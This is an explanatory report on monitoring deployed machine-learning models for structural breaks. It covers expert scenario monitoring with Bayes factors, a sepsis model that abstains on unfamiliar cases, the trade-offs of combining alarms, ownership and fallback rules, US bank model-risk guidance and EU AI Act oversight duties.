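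The teams had little trouble detecting change. Six of the seven teams tracked their model's predictions over time, but predictions can rise and fall for harmless reasons. To learn whether a shift mattered, teams often asked analysts, who watch the live data and know about marketing campaigns or supply problems.

Skipping that step could backfire. At a financial-technology firm, temporary events often distorted the training data, and the retrained model adapted to them and performed worse once they ended.

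When predictions at the same firm shifted in every subgroup at once, the team took this as a sign of an internal fault, because a national holiday would more likely have affected only one country. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system that fed the model. The team also got fewer false alarms by looking for signals that moved together, such as a rise in missing values along with a change in predictions.

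Many teams relied on other staff to notice bad outputs. A participant from an e-commerce firm said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." But a faulty filter at the same firm discarded a quarter of its data for a few months before the team noticed. At the financial-technology firm, people spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting. The firm recorded such changes, but nobody had linked those records to the alarms.

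Software could match alarms to settings changes well, since both have exact dates. The teams had no similar log of events outside the firm, so they still had to ask someone to explain those. Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and did not examine dashboards or incident records, so they report no detection delays or false alarm rates.

### Recording what experts know in advance

An analyst may be asleep when the alarm goes off, or may have left the firm. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting experts' knowledge before anything goes wrong.

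One example is an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, but the model's predictions still hold. If a rival advertises to young people, the shop's young customers start to leave and the model is wrong about them. An input test raises an alarm in both cases, though only the second needs a response.

Under the proposal, experts describe each such event in advance. They estimate how it would change the model's inputs, how sure they are, how long the change would last and what the firm should do. When an input test later raises an alarm, software compares the new data with each scenario:

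Bayes factor = P(new data | scenario) / P(new data | business as usual)

Suppose an expert at the British shop expects a rival's opening to cut weekly customer numbers, one of the model's inputs, to 60% of normal. The numbers usually vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A rival opens, and customer numbers fall to 85% of normal. If the expert gave the estimate a standard deviation of 20 points, the Bayes factor would be about 105, which strongly favours the expert's scenario. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 0.35, and the software would favour business as usual.

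An expert who is wrong and overconfident can therefore hide a real event. A vague scenario fits many events, so it can seem to be confirmed when something else happened. If a faulty door counter had missed 15% of customers, the Bayes factor would also have been 105. The Bayes factor compares the scenario only with business as usual, so it can't rule out explanations that nobody wrote down.

The proposal also allows an automatic response when the Bayes factor passes a chosen threshold. The firm might restore an earlier version of the model if the change keeps coming back, use a simpler model for a while if the change is brief, or retrain from scratch if it is abrupt and lasting.

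Leest and colleagues tested the method only on simulated scenarios, with a threshold of 5. The method identified the scenarios more accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth, or when experts with poor estimates admitted to being unsure. The study left open whether real experts can describe events in enough detail, whether the software would then identify those events accurately enough, and whether engineers would find it useful. No participant in the later focus groups used such a method in production.

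The method has two limitations that more accurate estimates would not fix. It starts only after an input alarm, so it can't help with a break that doesn't change the inputs. It also requires someone to have imagined the event beforehand. Few retailers would have written a lockdown scenario in 2019, but a rough match can still be useful, as it was for the consumer-goods company that turned to its hurricane models in 2020.

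### Flags from the model itself

A model can also raise a flag by withholding a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called COMPOSER that does this. COMPOSER condenses a patient's records into a short list of numbers and compares that list with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the patient isn't similar enough to either group, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

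COMPOSER was trained and tested on records from 515,720 patients at two American health systems. Across more than six million predictions, it declined to classify the patient about 20% of the time for those without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In the second system's intensive care units, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

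We can't credit abstention alone for COMPOSER's few false alarms, because COMPOSER also handled missing data differently from the simpler network. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with so few false alarms unless correct alarms also became rarer or the two measures count alarms differently.

COMPOSER missed fewer than 10% of patients with sepsis in every group tested. In the typical group, it abstained from predicting throughout the critical period for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

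Abstention protects individual patients before anyone knows whether a break has happened. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and review the model when that share changes. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 25% in a week with 10,000 predictions. Many of those predictions concern the same patients, but even if they were equivalent to only 500 independent ones, chance would usually move the share by less than two points. The team's last test period ended in February 2020, so it doesn't show how the share would have changed during the pandemic.

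A model that abstains on unfamiliar cases will still make confident mistakes when familiar cases start to have different outcomes. Abstention would probably not have prevented the Pennsylvania cancer model's errors on patients with no recent tests, because such patients were common enough before the pandemic that they would not have looked unusual.

A separate monitor can detect changes that no single case reveals. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, each of them may still resemble someone in the training data, so the model might not abstain on any of them. A monitor that compares this month's patients with last year's would detect the change.

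| Source of the flag | Breaks it can see | Breaks it misses | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by abstaining | Those that bring in unfamiliar cases | New outcomes for familiar cases | Users treat "don't know" as "no risk" |
| Input monitor | Those that change the mix of cases | Changes in P(Y\|X) that leave the inputs alone | It raises alarms for harmless shifts |
| Error tracker | Those that make the model's errors worse | Those whose outcomes never arrive | Its alarm comes after the label delay |
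| Person | Announced events and failures that disrupt someone's work | Small shifts and silent failures | The person stops checking, or sees breaks in noise |

Abstention also creates more work for staff. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by why the model abstained, so that a patient with too much missing data might get more laboratory tests. After a large break, a model might abstain so often that staff could not keep up.

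### Acting on one alarm or two

A firm with both a monitor and experts has to decide whether to act on one alarm or wait for both. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of harmful breaks within a week and the experts catch 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of the breaks. A firm that acts on either alarm therefore catches 85%, while one that waits for both catches 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

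A firm that acts when either the monitor or the experts raise an alarm will also act on the false alarms of both. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in ten weeks of the year and the experts in four. If these weeks fall at random, the firm will act wrongly in about 13 weeks a year. If it waits for both alarms in the same week, it will act wrongly less than once a year.

The 85% depends heavily on the misses being independent. In general,

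caught by either = 85% − s

caught by both = 35% + s

where s is the amount by which the share of breaks that both miss exceeds 15%. If the experts miss every break that the monitor misses, s is 15 points. The firm then catches 70% with either alarm, the same as with the monitor alone, and the experts contribute only false alarms.

The monitor and the experts are likely to share blind spots because some breaks are harder for both to detect. Suppose half of the breaks are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, and the experts catch 90% and 10%. Their overall rates are still 70% and 50%. But together they miss about half of the subtle breaks, so acting on either alarm catches 75% of all breaks. The experts add 5 points to the monitor's rate, instead of the 15 they would add if their misses were independent of the monitor's.

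Experts add more if they are best at the breaks the monitor often misses. Suppose they catch 30% of the breaks that are easy for the monitor and 70% of those that are hard for it. Their overall rate is again 50%, but acting on either alarm now catches 90%. A firm may therefore gain more from an expert who talks to customers than from one who reads a dashboard of the same data the monitor uses, even if the second expert catches more breaks alone.

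Few firms could measure from their own records how often humans and monitors miss the same breaks. With one harmful break a year, a firm would have ten cases after a decade. If both had missed the same two, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The records would also leave out any break that nobody found.

The best rule also depends on the cost of pausing a model that works. The table assumes independent misses, one harmful break a year, and £100,000 in damage from each break that the firm doesn't catch within a week.

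| The firm pauses the model when | Breaks caught | Wrong pauses a year | Yearly cost if a wrong pause costs £1,000 | Yearly cost if a wrong pause costs £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either raises an alarm | 85% | 13.2 | £28,000 | £147,000 |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 70% | 10 | £40,000 | £130,000 |
| The experts raise an alarm | 50% | 4 | £54,000 | £90,000 |
| Both raise an alarm | 35% | 0.8 | £66,000 | £73,000 |

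The firm should act on any alarm when a wrong pause costs little. If a wrong pause costs ten times as much, the whole ranking reverses and the firm does best to wait for both alarms, although it then misses about two-thirds of the breaks.

A firm can avoid much of this trade-off by investigating every alarm before deciding whether to pause. If a £500 investigation could reliably tell real breaks from false alarms, responding to either alarm would cost about £22,000 a year, however much a wrong pause cost. This is a best case because it assumes a quick and correct diagnosis, which the teams in the focus groups struggled to make.

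### Who may switch the model off

Software can replace a failing model with a simpler one in seconds, at any hour. A person may not see the alarm until Monday, or may have stopped checking alarms because most are false. Where a broken model does serious damage every hour, a firm has good reason to let the monitor act alone.

But a monitor often can't tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, and pausing a model can also do harm. An attacker who learned what triggers an automatic fallback might also set it off, then exploit the weaker model that takes over.

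Requiring human confirmation prevents many wrong pauses, but it adds delay and misses some breaks. It is slightly less strict than waiting for two independent alarms, because an expert who receives an alarm knows where to look. The firm in the example catches 63% of breaks if experts confirm 90% of the monitor's real alarms, but only 35% if they distrust the monitor and confirm half.

A firm could also switch to the fallback first and ask a person afterwards. Suppose a broken model costs h for each hour it stays on, and replacing a sound model costs k an hour. Switching first is cheaper when

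(odds that the alarm is real) × h > k

The monitor in the example raises 0.7 real alarms and ten false ones a year, so the odds that an alarm is real are 0.07. Switching to the fallback while an alarm awaits review is therefore worthwhile only if a broken model does more than 14 times as much damage per hour as an unnecessary fallback. The length of the wait doesn't affect the comparison, because both kinds of damage grow in proportion to it.

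A good fallback makes automatic switching much easier to justify. A shop that replaces its forecast with last week's average sales may lose little in a day, but a hospital that turns off sepsis alerts and has no other system loses whatever benefit the alerts provided. Automatic retraining is harder to justify than a temporary fallback because the model may learn a pattern that is about to disappear, as happened at the financial-technology firm.

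People need a way to stop the model without waiting for the monitor. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital had good reason to want its sepsis alerts paused, and requiring a statistical alarm first would only have delayed the pause.

### Owners, deadlines and written assumptions

An alarm is useless if nobody is responsible for responding to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard about this problem at three workshops on monitoring AI systems in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

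Rao and colleagues identify several gaps that bear directly on structural breaks, but they don't recommend solutions. Practitioners lack agreed baselines, thresholds for corrective action and good data on true outcomes, and they have trouble detecting drift. How to combine automated monitoring with human checks remains an open question. Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

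Naming one owner for each model would answer the participant's question about who can act. The owner needs a duty to investigate, the authority to pause the model, and a deputy to cover holidays. Having one owner matters most where several teams share a system. In the focus groups, data engineers usually checked the source data and machine-learning teams watched the predictions, so one team could be the first to see a fault that started with another.

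A response deadline matters as much as a fast detector. A monitor might take 14 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the team reviews alarms once a month, the average wait for a review adds another 15 days, roughly doubling the delay. A deadline can also settle part of the argument over automatic fallback. The owner might have four hours to respond to a serious alarm before the software switches to the simpler model, so that an unanswered alarm doesn't leave a failing model running.

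The owner also needs to know which assumptions the model depends on. Some teams already write down simple ones. One e-commerce team in the focus groups expected about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive, and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that either the population or the model had changed. Only two of the seven groups described written checks of this kind. In five, some of the knowledge needed to judge whether the model was right was known to people but not written down.

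For the British shop's clothing forecast, a written statement might look like this.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can enter the shop | An announcement of closures | Operations manager | Replace the forecast the same day |
| Discounts raise sales about as much as last year | Two weeks of unusual errors on discounted clothes | Pricing manager | Investigate within two working days |
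| The tills record every sale | Zero sales of a product that normally sells daily | Data engineer | Exclude the faulty data within four hours |

With such a statement, a manager, or a language model reading the news, could identify which forecasts a lockdown announcement affects. The language model would also have a list of relevant events, which should reduce its false alarms. The statement would still not include any assumption that nobody had thought to write down.

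### American bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators published SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes good practice as naming who is responsible for key activities, including monitoring, and having procedures for responding to problems. It also says banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when their products, clients or market conditions change.

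The guidance also tells banks to consider risks from assumptions that several models share. A single break could undermine them all at once. For example, several credit models might treat a borrower with no missed payments as financially healthy. When lenders let customers postpone payments in 2020, all of these models would have become less reliable, and comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem.

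SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the regulators describe as new and changing quickly. It does cover other AI models, so it applies to a conventional fraud or credit-scoring model but not to a language model that reads the news for signs of a break. The regulators still expect banks to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out through their own risk management. The OCC, one of the three regulators, announced a plan in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

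The guidance also excludes rules that involve no statistical or economic theory. This could exclude many decisions, since a bank engineer in the focus groups estimated that their organization had about 100 times as many rules as models. A rule can also become outdated after a break, for instance if it blocks any large online order from a customer who used to shop in person.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

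### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary sales forecasts. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. That awareness may not help much, because experts often stop checking a system that usually works.

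The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". They therefore can't wait for proof of a break, though a break that reduces only the firm's profits would not trigger this duty.

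The Act lets deployers organize their own staff and resources, and does not specify whether software or a person should flag a break first. Financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules EU financial law already sets for them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to help providers comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

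A separate duty to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents may already apply to some providers. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention the articles on monitoring after sale, which supports this date. But it covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how authorities could enforce the monitoring duty before those rules apply.

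Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties, because a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private firm that keeps running an old credit model through a structural break could therefore remain exempt, but it would have to comply if it substantially redesigned the model in response.
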